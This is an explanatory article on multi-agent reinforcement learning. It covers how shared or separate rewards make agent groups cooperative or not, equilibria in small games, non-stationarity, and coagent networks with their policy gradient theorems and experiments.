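# Shared and separate objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

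## What makes a group of learning agents cooperative or non-cooperative?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment, such as a warehouse, a board game, a market, or a single machine whose parts each make some of its decisions. After every action, an agent receives a number, called its reward, and it gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. The designer chooses what each agent's reward depends on. If all the agents learn from the same reward, researchers call the group fully cooperative. If each learns from its own reward, they call the group non-cooperative, even if the separate rewards often agree. These labels describe only the training, and agents sometimes help one another despite having separate rewards or get in each other's way despite sharing one.

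### From one learner to several

With a single agent, the standard model is the Markov decision process. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, list its five ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore how it got there. Its rule for choosing is its policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning aims at a large return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

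$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35.

Reinforcement learning algorithms seek a high expected return in two main ways. Q-learning estimates the return that follows each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every step. Policy-gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, and change them in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Q-learning is proven to reach the correct values for finite problems under suitable conditions, but the proof holds only if the environment's rules stay fixed.

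Other learners break the assumption that an action's risks don't depend on what the agent plans to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with a traveller choosing among three bridges over a river. One bridge is safe, one lies under a cliff that sheds rocks, and one has cobras. By watching for a while, the traveller might estimate the risks at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the snakes, and those figures hold whatever the traveller plans to do. But if an armed pursuer is on the far bank, the danger at each bridge depends on where the pursuer waits, which depends on where the pursuer expects the traveller to cross. The traveller can't determine that danger just by counting past events.

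The usual model for this situation is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which goes back to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley. The agents share one set of states, but each agent $i$ has its own actions and its own reward function $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$. The joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ lists what all $N$ agents do at that step, and both the next state and every agent's reward depend on the whole list. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is a table of payoffs that the agents play repeatedly.

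*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the field's standard textbook, uses a running example in which robots on a grid collect apples. Every robot and every apple has a level, and a group of robots can collect an apple only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. Each robot has six possible actions (four moves, "collect" and "do nothing"), so a single controller for three robots would have to choose among $6^3 = 216$ options at every step. Three separate agents would each choose among six, which is one reason to use several agents.

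The designer can give all of these robots +1 whenever any of them collects an apple, or reward only the robots that took part in collecting it. Under the individual scheme, a robot benefits from reaching a light apple before the others but needs their help with a heavy one. Both versions have the same grid, moves and transition function. Only the reward functions $R_i$ differ, so they alone determine whether the game is cooperative.

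### Identical, opposed and everything between

A game is fully cooperative when all agents have the same reward function, $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N$. Such games are also called common-reward, common-payoff or team games. A game is zero-sum when the rewards add up to zero for every state and joint action, $\sum_i R_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = 0$. With two agents, $R_2 = -R_1$, so one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess or Go. With three or more, not every pair of agents has to be in conflict, because two can both gain at the expense of a third.

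A general-sum game places no restriction on the rewards. The other two cases are technically special instances of it, but people mostly use the term (or "mixed-motive") for games where the agents' interests partly agree. Examples include markets and most systems whose agents have different owners. Some environments combine the cases. In football, an example in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), teammates share a reward and the two teams have opposite rewards. It therefore makes sense to ask which agents share an objective before calling a whole environment cooperative.

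According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a common reward is the only reward structure in which "optimal" is unambiguous. A set of policies, one per agent, produces a list of returns. With a common reward, all the returns in a list are equal, so any two lists can be ranked. But if one set of policies yields (6, 2) and another yields (3, 4), neither is better until somebody decides how to weigh the agents against each other. This is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a solution differently for each reward structure: a cooperative optimum for teams, a worst-case (minimax) policy for zero-sum games, and an equilibrium for the rest.

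One common set-up looks like a borderline case. Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, study agents that each earn their own stream of rewards, and they still call the task fully cooperative. What makes it so is that each agent tries to maximise the sum of everybody's rewards. Write the quantity that agent $i$ learns from as

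$$R_i'(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j(s,\mathbf{a}).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $i$, so all the agents have the same training objective, which is the definition of a common reward. Du and colleagues describe a variant in which the team maximises its average reward. This team is also cooperative, because dividing by $N$ does not change which policies are best.

Individual rewards are useful even when the agents maximise only their total. Freed and colleagues point out that they are the more general description. Any common reward can be rewritten as $N$ identical individual rewards, but a set of differing rewards cannot in general be reduced to one. Individual rewards also record how much each agent earned, which a learning algorithm can use.

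How much the agents need to coordinate also depends on the form of the sum. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) has a version in which each agent's term depends only on the state and that agent's own action. In a one-step game, the agents would have nothing to coordinate, because maximising each term separately would maximise the total. Over many steps, the agents still affect one another through the state. Freed and colleagues let every reward depend on all the agents' actions, and explicitly do not assume that selfish learning would give a satisfactory result.

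Maximising the sum of returns also doesn't ensure fairness. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the pairs of returns (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 3) all add up to 6, so a team that learns from the sum has no reason to prefer the even split. A designer who cares about the distribution could instead use the product as the shared objective. The products are 5, 8 and 9, so the even split scores highest.

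### Two meanings of "non-cooperative"

Game theorists used the terms "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" before researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning did, and their distinction does not depend on whether the players' interests agree. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, non-cooperative game theory covers situations in which nobody can enforce the players' choice of strategy, while cooperative game theory allows players to make binding agreements before play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* makes the same distinction and mentions coalition building as a typical subject of cooperative game theory.

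In machine learning, "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" describe the agents' rewards. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) defines the non-cooperative branch as a set of linked learning problems in which each agent has a distinct reward function that depends on all agents' actions.

Machine-learning researchers call two robots with an identical reward fully cooperative, even if the robots have no means of committing to a plan. A game theorist would analyse the same robots with non-cooperative tools, because they cannot make binding agreements. These descriptions are compatible, which explains why the Nash equilibrium, a concept from non-cooperative game theory, often appears in papers about teams. Most learning agents cannot make binding agreements, so by the game theorist's criterion nearly the whole field is non-cooperative.

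### Shared information, shared parameters, shared bodies

Agents can have a great deal in common without having an objective in common, and discussions of "cooperative" systems often blur this.

How much agents can observe does not determine whether they are cooperative. Both players in a chess game see the entire board, yet their rewards are exactly opposed. The robots in a search-and-rescue team can share a single reward even if they have no radio contact and each sees only its immediate surroundings (researchers model this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). Engineers can also pool all the agents' observations during training in a simulator and remove that access afterwards, which changes what the agents know but not their objectives.

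Whether agents share network parameters is an implementation choice and does not determine whether they are cooperative. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learns by playing against itself, using one neural network for two agents whose rewards are exact opposites. In chess, as Albrecht and colleagues explain, the program rotates the board by 180 degrees and swaps the colours of the pieces when the turn passes, so that the network always receives the position from the point of view of the player to move. It also flips the sign of the estimated outcome.

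Sharing parameters can also hinder agents that have a common objective. In another of the textbook's examples, two agents earn a common reward only when they have reached two different landmarks. If they use identical policies, they cannot learn the best solution, because it requires them to behave differently. Adding an index number to each agent's input solves this in theory but may not be enough in practice.

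Finally, an agent is a decision-maker and need not correspond to one physical object. One central agent can steer three robots, and many agents can run one machine. Albrecht and colleagues imagine a power plant with 1,000 control variables, which engineers divide among several learners so that each handles a manageable part. These learners are sub-agents, parts of a larger system that each have a reward signal. They might all learn from the plant's total output, or one might learn from fuel costs and another from temperature. Being in the same plant does not determine whether they share a reward. Sub-agents are even more closely connected in a coagent network, where many small policies jointly produce a single action, but that does not determine what each one learns from either.

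### Equilibrium in two small games

Two payoff tables can show most of the effects of the choice of reward. In each game, agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 picks a column at the same time, and then the game ends. Each cell lists agent 1's reward first.

The pure coordination game, which Albrecht and colleagues use as well, has a common reward:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
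| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The prisoner's dilemma has separate rewards. Its actions carry the names "cooperate" and "defect", which adds yet another use of the word, this time for a move in the game:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. If $U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ is agent $i$'s expected return when it follows $\pi_i$ and the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, the condition is

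$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i'.$$

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this one-shot kind has at least one, as long as the players may randomise.

The coordination game has three equilibria. In two of them, the agents both play A or both play B, and they get 10. In the third, each agent chooses by tossing a fair coin. Both actions then yield 5 on average, so neither agent can do better by changing its policy alone, and the pair gets half of what it could. An equilibrium therefore need not be the best joint policy, although in a common-reward game the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one agent would help them all.

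The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both agents defect. If the other agent cooperates, defecting earns a reward of 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game in which each agent does better by defecting, but all do worse when all defect, is called a social dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much older example, which some commentators find in Plato's references to the battle of Delium. Each soldier reasons that his own presence will hardly affect the outcome, so he has reason to run. The line collapses even if all the soldiers would have preferred that everyone stand and fight.

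If the designer trains both agents in the prisoner's dilemma on the sum of their rewards, each receives 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one does, and 2 when both defect. Cooperating now raises an agent's reward from 5 to 6 if the other cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the other defects. Since cooperation is better in either case, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This remedy requires someone with the authority to set both agents' objectives. A designer has that authority over the parts of one system, but nobody has it over two competing firms, for example.

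### An environment that moves

An equilibrium describes a place where learning might come to rest. Getting there is harder, because from the position of any one learner the other learners are part of the environment, and they keep changing. This is non-stationarity. For agent $i$, the probability of reaching the next state is an average over what everybody else might do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s).$$

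The true transition function $P$ on the right stays fixed, but $P_i$ and agent $i$'s expected rewards change as the other agents update their policies $\pi_j$.

In the coordination game, let $q$ be the probability that agent 2 plays A. For agent 1, A is worth $10q$ and B is worth $10(1-q)$. If agent 2's learning takes $q$ from 0.8 to 0.3, the value of A falls from 8 to 3 while B rises from 2 to 7. What agent 1 had learned about the two actions is now wrong, including which is better. The agents have identical rewards, so non-stationarity can arise without any conflict of interest.

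In the prisoner's dilemma, let $q$ be the probability that agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1's expected payoff is $3q$ if it cooperates and $1 + 4q$ if it defects. Defecting always yields $1 + q$ more, so it remains the better action in a single round even though agent 1's environment also changes with $q$.

Even a single learner's estimates depend on its own later behaviour, which changes as it learns. This problem is considerably worse with several learners. Albrecht and colleagues report that the conditions under which single-agent methods provably converge are usually not sufficient with more than one learner, and that the known guarantees hold only in restricted types of game.

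### What the choice of reward affects

The choice between common and individual rewards affects the training signal. Under a common reward, a single number reflects every agent's actions. Suppose three of the apple-collecting robots try to collect at the same moment. Two succeed together, while the third fails because its level is too low. All three receive +1, so the learning rule reinforces the third robot's useless attempt along with the rest. Du and colleagues consider individual rewards easier to learn from for this reason. Individual rewards don't fully solve the problem, because an agent's own reward can still depend on what others did.

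Whether agents share a reward also affects how they coordinate. Agents with a common reward never disagree about which outcome is best, but they may still have to settle on one of several equally good ones, like A and B above. Separate rewards can add disagreement about which outcome is best. In the game of Chicken, as Albrecht and colleagues present it, one equilibrium gives the agents rewards of 7 and 2 and another gives them 2 and 7, so each agent has reason to hold out for the equilibrium that gives it 7.

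A common reward can also make learning more stable. If agents that share a reward improve their policies one at a time, each improvement raises everyone's return, so the team's return can only go up. This may fail when agents change policies simultaneously. Suppose two agents are rewarded only for choosing the same action, and one plays A while the other plays B. Each would gain by switching alone, but if both switch at once they still get nothing. Agents with separate rewards generally have no such common measure of progress, although in potential games a single function tracks every agent's gains. Rock-paper-scissors has no such function. Paper is the best reply to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors, so two agents that keep adopting the best reply to each other's last move can cycle indefinitely.

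## How can a network of policies act as one agent?

Several learners can together choose a single action. One small policy reads the sensors and outputs a signal, others turn that signal into further signals, and the last one picks the action that the environment receives. To an outside observer, the network is one agent with one policy. Each policy inside it is a sub-agent that updates its own parameters. If every sub-agent treats the others as part of its environment and follows the policy gradient of the same return, the network's parameters change, on average, in the same direction as they would if a single learner controlled them all.

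### A mapping between state and action

The idea grew out of the need to find the intermediate mappings that many reinforcement learning systems depend on. A robot may need features that summarise its sensor readings, "motor primitives" that bundle many motor commands into one, or skills that last several steps and so need a rule for when to stop. Researchers usually searched for such mappings with a heuristic, such as choosing features that preserve the distances between states, and hoped that the return would rise as well. *Conjugate Markov Decision Processes* (Thomas and Barto, 2011) proposed searching directly for the mapping that gives the highest return.

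They start from an ordinary Markov decision process, which they call the base problem, and insert a mapping $f$ between its states and its actions. In state $s$, the mapping outputs some $u$ from a set $U$ with probability $f(u \mid s)$. The agent receives both $s$ and $u$ and picks action $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, u)$, where $\theta$ stands for the agent's adjustable parameters. Together the two stages form one policy for the base problem:

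$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_u f(u \mid s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s, u).$$

The output $u$ might be a feature, a bundle of motor commands or the probability of ending a skill. Thomas and Barto do not restrict how the agent uses it.

The aim is to find the pair $(\theta, f)$ with the highest expected return. With $f$ fixed, finding $\theta$ is a standard reinforcement learning problem in which the agent's state is the pair $(s, u)$. With $\theta$ fixed, finding $f$ means solving another Markov decision process, called the conjugate Markov decision process (CoMDP). The learner that solves the CoMDP is called the coagent.

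### The coagent's own decision problem

In the CoMDP, the states are those of the base problem and the coagent's action is $u$. What follows from $u$ depends on the agent as well as on the environment, so the transition function combines the two:

$$P^C(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s, u)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is an average over the actions that could have caused the move, weighted by how likely each of them was. If $R(s,a,s')$ is the expected reward in the base problem, then

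$$R^C(s, u, s') = \frac{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s, u)\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s, a, s')}{\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s, u)\, P(s' \mid s, a)}.$$

Suppose that after the coagent outputs $u = 1$, the agent steers a robot left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Going left gives a reward of −1 and leads to a door with probability 0.5. Going right gives a reward of 0 and leads to the door with probability 0.2. The robot therefore reaches the door with probability $0.45 + 0.02 = 0.47$. If it does, the probability that it went left is $0.45/0.47$, or about 0.96, so the expected reward for that transition is about −0.96. The coagent outputs $u$, receives a reward and a new state, and learns from them as any reinforcement learner would, without having to calculate any of these values.

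Thomas and Barto prove three theorems about this construction. According to Theorem 1, every state has the same value in the CoMDP as in the base problem, whatever the mapping, as long as $\theta$ stays fixed. Their proof goes step by step through time. Both descriptions begin with the same distribution over states, and each step yields the same expected reward and the same distribution over next states. Theorem 2 follows directly: the optimal policies of the CoMDP are exactly the best mappings for that agent. Theorem 3 concerns gradients. Write $J$ for the expected return on the base problem, and $J_A$ and $J_C$ for the expected returns in the agent's problem and in the CoMDP. If both policies are differentiable, then

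$$\nabla J = \left[\frac{\partial J_A}{\partial \theta_A},\ \frac{\partial J_C}{\partial \theta_C}\right],$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_C$ are the parameters of the agent and the coagent. Each learner, by computing the gradient of its own problem, supplies its part of the gradient for the whole.

Theorem 1 is also why Thomas and Barto can call their framework fully cooperative multi-agent learning. Agent and coagent receive the same reward at every step and have the same expected return, so neither can gain at the other's expense. *Asynchronous Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Nota and Thomas, 2020) also describes coagents as a special case of multi-agent reinforcement learning, though an unusual one. Coagents together produce one action, while in most multi-agent problems the agents appear separately in the environment and their objectives may or may not coincide.

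Treating the search for a mapping as a problem that unfolds over time lets a coagent learn a value function, so it can observe a few steps and estimate the rewards that follow. A general optimiser such as simulated annealing would instead try each candidate $f$ for some number of steps and score it by the rewards received. Thomas and Barto point out that a short trial misses later consequences, while a long one gives a noisy score and slows improvement.

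### Taking turns or learning at once

In principle, a designer could now use coordinate ascent, which means fixing $f$ and training the agent to its optimum, then fixing $\theta$ and training the coagent to its optimum, and repeating. Thomas and Barto list its practical drawbacks. Someone has to decide when each phase is over, performance may drop at the start of each phase, and the agent may adapt so closely to the initial mapping that no other mapping works with it. The last problem is a familiar coordination failure, in which an agent that has learned to interpret a poor code does worse, at first, with a better one.

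Their approximate version, APCA(*k*), runs as follows at each time step:

1. The coagent draws $u$ from its policy, given the state $s$.
2. The agent draws the action $a$ from its own policy, given $s$ and $u$.
3. The environment returns a reward and the next state, and the learners choose their next outputs.
4. One of the learners updates its parameters. The agent does so for $k$ steps, then the coagent for $k$ steps, and so on.

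With $k = 1$ they alternate at every step, and with a very large $k$ the procedure approaches coordinate ascent. Thomas and Barto use $k = 0$ to mean that both update at every step, so neither ever has a stable environment. The available guarantee is for APCA(∞), which Thomas and Barto consider impractical. It reaches a local optimum in finite problems when the learners provably find an optimal policy. For $k = 0$, Thomas and Barto say only that Theorem 3 suggests policy-gradient learners may have a guarantee.

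An agent and a coagent together form an agent, so the same construction can be applied again. A designer who thinks another feature would help can add another coagent with its own CoMDP, and repeating this builds a coagent network. All the CoMDPs have the same value function, so a single critic can estimate it. After each step, the critic computes how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted, and broadcasts this number, the temporal-difference error, to all the coagents. Thomas and Barto compare the broadcast to dopamine in animal brains. *Policy Gradient Coagent Networks* (Thomas, 2011) gives an update rule of this kind, in which each module uses only its input, its output and the broadcast error.

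### The coagent policy gradient theorem

The general result concerns a network of $m$ coagents without loops. To produce an action, the coagents upstream of coagent $i$ first turn the state $S_t$ into outputs $U_t^{\text{pre}}$. Coagent $i$ then receives its local state $X_t = (S_t, U_t^{\text{pre}})$, any part of which it may ignore, and draws its output $U_t$ with probability $\pi_i(U_t \mid X_t)$, which depends on its parameters $\theta_i$. Finally, the rest of the network turns that output into the action $A_t$.

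Suppose coagent $i$ ignores this structure and runs REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, on its inputs, its outputs and the reward. REINFORCE makes an output more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. The expected update is the local policy gradient:

$$\Delta_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \ln \pi_i(U_t \mid X_t)\; G_t\Big].$$

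Here $\nabla_{\theta_i}$ is the gradient with respect to the coagent's own parameters, and $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onward, the same number for every coagent. The theorem that Kostas and colleagues prove is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \left[\Delta_1(\theta_1),\ \Delta_2(\theta_2),\ \dots,\ \Delta_m(\theta_m)\right].$$

The local gradients, placed side by side, are the gradient of the whole network's return.

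The reason is easiest to follow for a single decision. The probability that the network produces a particular chain of outputs is a product with one factor per coagent. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln \Pr(\text{chain}) = \ln \pi_1 + \ln \pi_2 + \dots + \ln \pi_m.$$

If no two coagents share parameters, only one term depends on $\theta_i$, so the derivatives of the other terms with respect to $\theta_i$ are zero. The other coagents still affect how often each chain occurs and what reward follows it, but the experience coagent $i$ learns from already reflects these effects, so it needs no formula for them. Coagents therefore do not need backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works backwards through every connection to compute how a small change in each unit would alter the final output.

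The theorem concerns the gradient at the current parameters, so non-stationarity doesn't invalidate it. When one coagent changes, the others' gradients change too, and each must re-estimate its own from new experience. Coagents that update together, for example at the end of each episode, take one joint step along the estimated gradient. Kostas and colleagues add that if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and some technical conditions hold, the return converges and its gradient goes to zero.

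### An example with one hidden unit

In a simple example, a network of two coagents makes one decision and earns a reward of 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. A hidden unit outputs 1 with probability $p = 0.5$ and otherwise 0. An output unit receives this signal and picks the action, which is right with probability 0.8 after a 1 and 0.3 after a 0. The hidden unit's CoMDP is therefore a choice between outputting 1, with an expected reward of 0.8, and outputting 0, with an expected reward of 0.3.

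The expected return of the network is

$$J(p) = 0.8p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.5p,$$

so the global gradient with respect to $p$ is 0.5. To find the local gradient, we need only the hidden unit's outputs and the rewards. The derivative of the log-probability is $1/p = 2$ when the unit outputs 1 and $-1/(1-p) = -2$ when it outputs 0. REINFORCE multiplies this by the reward:

| Hidden unit's output | Action | Probability | Gradient sample |
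|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.40 | +2 |
| 1 | wrong | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | right | 0.15 | −2 |
| 0 | wrong | 0.35 | 0 |

The average is $0.40 \times 2 - 0.15 \times 2 = 0.5$, the same as the global gradient. But each episode gives a sample of +2, −2 or 0, so the hidden unit needs many episodes to estimate the gradient well.

The output unit can learn at the same time. The gradient of the expected return is $p = 0.5$ with respect to the unit's chance of being right after a 1, and $1 - p = 0.5$ with respect to its chance of being right after a 0. If both units follow the exact gradient with a step size of 0.1, the three probabilities rise from 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.55, 0.85 and 0.35, and the expected return rises from 0.55 to 0.625.

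If the output unit's skill after a 1 had instead dropped to 0.2, the hidden unit's local gradient would have been $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, the same as the global gradient at that point. The hidden unit should then output a 1 less often.

### What was missing from the 2011 proof

Kostas and colleagues, who included Thomas from the 2011 paper, found two gaps in the original argument for Theorem 3. First, it covered only a network of one agent and one coagent. Second, Thomas and Barto had defined the CoMDP and shown that its gradient was a component of $\nabla J$, but they had not shown that the CoMDP describes the environment a coagent inside the network actually faces. The argument therefore left open whether the theorem applied to a coagent learning in the network.

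The repair begins with a more general definition. In the new CoMDP, the state is the coagent's full input $x = (s, u_{\text{pre}})$, which includes the signals from upstream. With $\pi_i^{\text{pre}}$ for the behaviour of the upstream coagents and $\pi_i^{\text{post}}$ for that of the coagents downstream, the transition function is

$$P^i(x, u, x') = \pi_i^{\text{pre}}(s', u'_{\text{pre}}) \sum_a \pi_i^{\text{post}}(x, u, a)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

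The sum plays the same role as in the 2011 version. The factor in front of it accounts for the new upstream signals, which depend only on the new state $s'$ because the upstream coagents compute them from scratch at every step.

Kostas and colleagues then show that the starting inputs, the transitions between inputs and the rewards have the same distributions in the CoMDP as in the running network, and that this remains true at every later step. The CoMDP's expected return therefore equals the network's, and the coagent's REINFORCE update is on average the CoMDP's gradient. It follows that the local update is on average the matching component of the global gradient, for any number of coagents.

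### A robot with 1,500 coagents

Before anyone had a complete proof, Thomas and Barto tested the idea on a simulated robot designed to be hard to control. The robot has to come within one unit of the centre of a 10-by-10-unit room. It senses only the distance to the nearest wall along each of 20 evenly spaced rays, not its own coordinates. Its 50 actuators point in different directions, and each one pushes the robot slightly when switched on. Since each can be on or off, there are $2^{50}$ possible actions, more than a thousand trillion. The pushes from random settings mostly cancel out, so an untrained robot hardly gets anywhere. Reaching the goal brings a reward of 1, but Thomas and Barto also added a misleading bonus along the way that draws the robot towards a different spot.

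The problem is divided among coagents that each output a single 0 or 1. A thousand of them turn the distance readings into binary features. Another 500 learn ten motor primitives, with one coagent for each of the 50 actuators in each primitive. The agent then chooses only among the ten primitives at each step. All the coagents learn simultaneously, as in APCA(0), and the 500 actuator coagents share one critic. The design specifies the number of features and primitives but not what any of them should be.

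Thomas and Barto also ran a modified task in which an actuator works only if both its neighbours are off, at double strength. The best pattern is then every other actuator on one side, which makes the coagents' dependence on one another more obvious. These are the average speeds:

| | Original task | Modified task |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| Learned primitives | 2.91 | 3.03 |
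| Maximum possible | 3.98 | 3.98 |

The learned primitives therefore reached about three quarters of the possible speed in both tasks. In a typical run, several of them produced fast movement in evenly spaced directions, which is what a person would want from a set of basic moves. The features also mattered, since control runs with 1,000 fixed random features failed to learn.

Thomas and Barto compared the coagent network with two methods without coagents on the original task. A simple policy-gradient method improved so slowly that its curve looked flat. The natural actor-critic, a leading method at the time, did as well as the coagent network in two thirds of its trials, but in the rest it failed to finish an episode within a million steps. It also needed about ten times as much arithmetic per step and had to invert a large matrix for each policy improvement. The search for good settings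 for the natural actor-critic took over a year of processor time, while the coagent network's settings were not optimised.

The comparison is favourable, but it comes from one invented task that suits the method, because the action space splits naturally into on-off choices. The policy gradient theorem also does not apply to the feature coagents, which learned by Q(λ), a relative of Q-learning. The network still learned, perhaps partly because its features were redundant. Thomas and Barto chose the feature coagents' learning settings at random, reasoning that the agent needs only a few good features out of the thousand.

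### Coagents that run at different speeds

The networks described so far compute everything once per time step, in a fixed order. Kostas and colleagues extend the theorem to asynchronous networks, whose coagents act at different times or rates, and to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops. They divide each time step into many very short steps. At each short step, a coagent either executes, which means it reads its input and draws a new output, or repeats its last output. The probability of executing can depend on the coagent's input. Loops are possible because a coagent can read any coagent's output from the previous short step.

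The local gradient changes in only one place. Let $E_t^i$ be 1 if coagent $i$ executes at short step $t$ and 0 if it does not:

$$\Delta_i(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, E_t^i\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \ln \pi_i(U_t \mid X_t)\; G_t\Big].$$

A coagent updates only for the steps when it made a choice, but the return $G_t$ still includes the rewards from all the steps in between. Together, these local gradients again form the gradient of the whole network.

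To prove it, Kostas and colleagues convert the new kind of network into an ordinary, loop-free network that behaves identically, so the earlier theorem applies. They remove the loops by storing every coagent's latest output in the state of an enlarged environment. They also replace each coagent with a pair. One decides whether to execute, and the other draws a new output or copies the stored one. The copying steps add nothing to the gradient because they involve no choice that depends on the parameters.

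This covers a well-known design for learning skills, the option-critic, which Bacon and colleagues published in 2017. An option is a skill with its own policy, which stays in control for a while until a termination rule ends it. Kostas and colleagues describe the design as three coagents:

- The termination coagent receives the state and the label of the current option, and outputs 1 to stop the option or 0 to continue.
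- The option chooser executes only after a 1, and then outputs the label of a new option.
- The action coagent receives the state and the current label, and picks the action according to that option's policy.

Bacon and colleagues derived gradients for the termination rules and the option policies through several steps of algebra. They gave no policy gradient for the option chooser and suggested other learning methods for it. In the coagent framework, each gradient comes from substituting that part's inputs and outputs into the formula above. For the option chooser, $E_t^i$ is the termination coagent's output. The substitution reproduces the two known gradients and supplies the third, so one method can train all three parts on the same return.

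### Coagents that share parameters

The proof for separate coagents assumed that each parameter appears in only one policy. Modern neural networks often use the same parameters in several places, which breaks this assumption. *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning* (2019) extended the coagent theorem to options that share parameters in the option-critic. Shokrian Zini, Pedramfar and colleagues (2020) proved the theorem for coagent networks in general, including those with shared parameters, in *Coagent Networks Revisited*. They treat the chain of coagents that act in one decision as a path, write its probability as a product and apply the product rule, which gives a shared parameter one term for each factor it appears in.

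*Coagent Networks* (Kostas, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) combined this result with the asynchronous one. The rule is to compute the gradient as if no parameters were shared, then add the entries that belong to the same parameter. If a network has three parameter slots with gradients $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, and the last two slots hold the same parameter, the gradient is $[g_1,\ g_2 + g_3]$. An image filter with nine parameters, applied at 64 positions, has 576 slots, and its gradient has nine entries, each the sum of 64 slot gradients.

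The designer chooses how finely to divide a network into coagents. A coagent can be a single neuron or a large neural network. Shokrian Zini and colleagues note that merging two neighbouring coagents into one leaves the policy gradient unchanged, since the agent has not changed. When the coagents are large networks, backpropagation can be used inside each one while the coagent rule connects them. The connections can then include components that backpropagation could not handle, such as a yes-or-no switch. The finest division, with one neuron per coagent, needs no backpropagation but gives noisier gradient estimates.

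The theorem also led Shokrian Zini and colleagues to correct how hierarchies of options are trained. Existing algorithms updated every option above the active one at every time step, but according to the theorem, an option's policy should learn only from the moments when it acts. Their version therefore saves the rewards and updates an option when control returns to it. In Four Rooms, a grid world where the goal moved to a random cell in every episode, their models generally learned faster than the earlier versions and used less computation per step, although adding options at the lowest level slowed learning.

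Research on coagent networks has continued at the University of Massachusetts, where it began. A 2025 doctoral dissertation there, *Coagent Networks*, brings together the asynchronous and shared-parameter results and reports that coagent networks can learn online on a real robot.

*Aviary* (2024) uses a related formalism for language agents, describing them as stochastic computation graphs, in which some nodes compute a fixed function and others draw a random output. An agent that writes out its reasoning and then calls a tool has two random nodes in a row. A document search followed by a model's answer has one fixed node and one random node. Kostas and colleagues call coagent networks the reinforcement learning precursor of these graphs. If each random node in such an agent learned from the same return by policy gradient, the coagent theorem would apply to the agent.

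### Separate agents with one payoff

A similar result for agents with separate bodies predates coagent networks. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, a conference paper from 2000 that was put online later, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) study teams whose members receive the same reward but observe different parts of the environment. They compare joint gradient ascent, in which a central learner adjusts all the policies together, with a distributed version, in which each agent runs the same algorithm on its own observations and actions without knowing what the others did. They prove that the two methods make identical updates at every step if the agents learn simultaneously from the same experience. The updates match because, as explained above, the logarithm turns a product of policies into a sum, and each agent's parameters appear in only one term.

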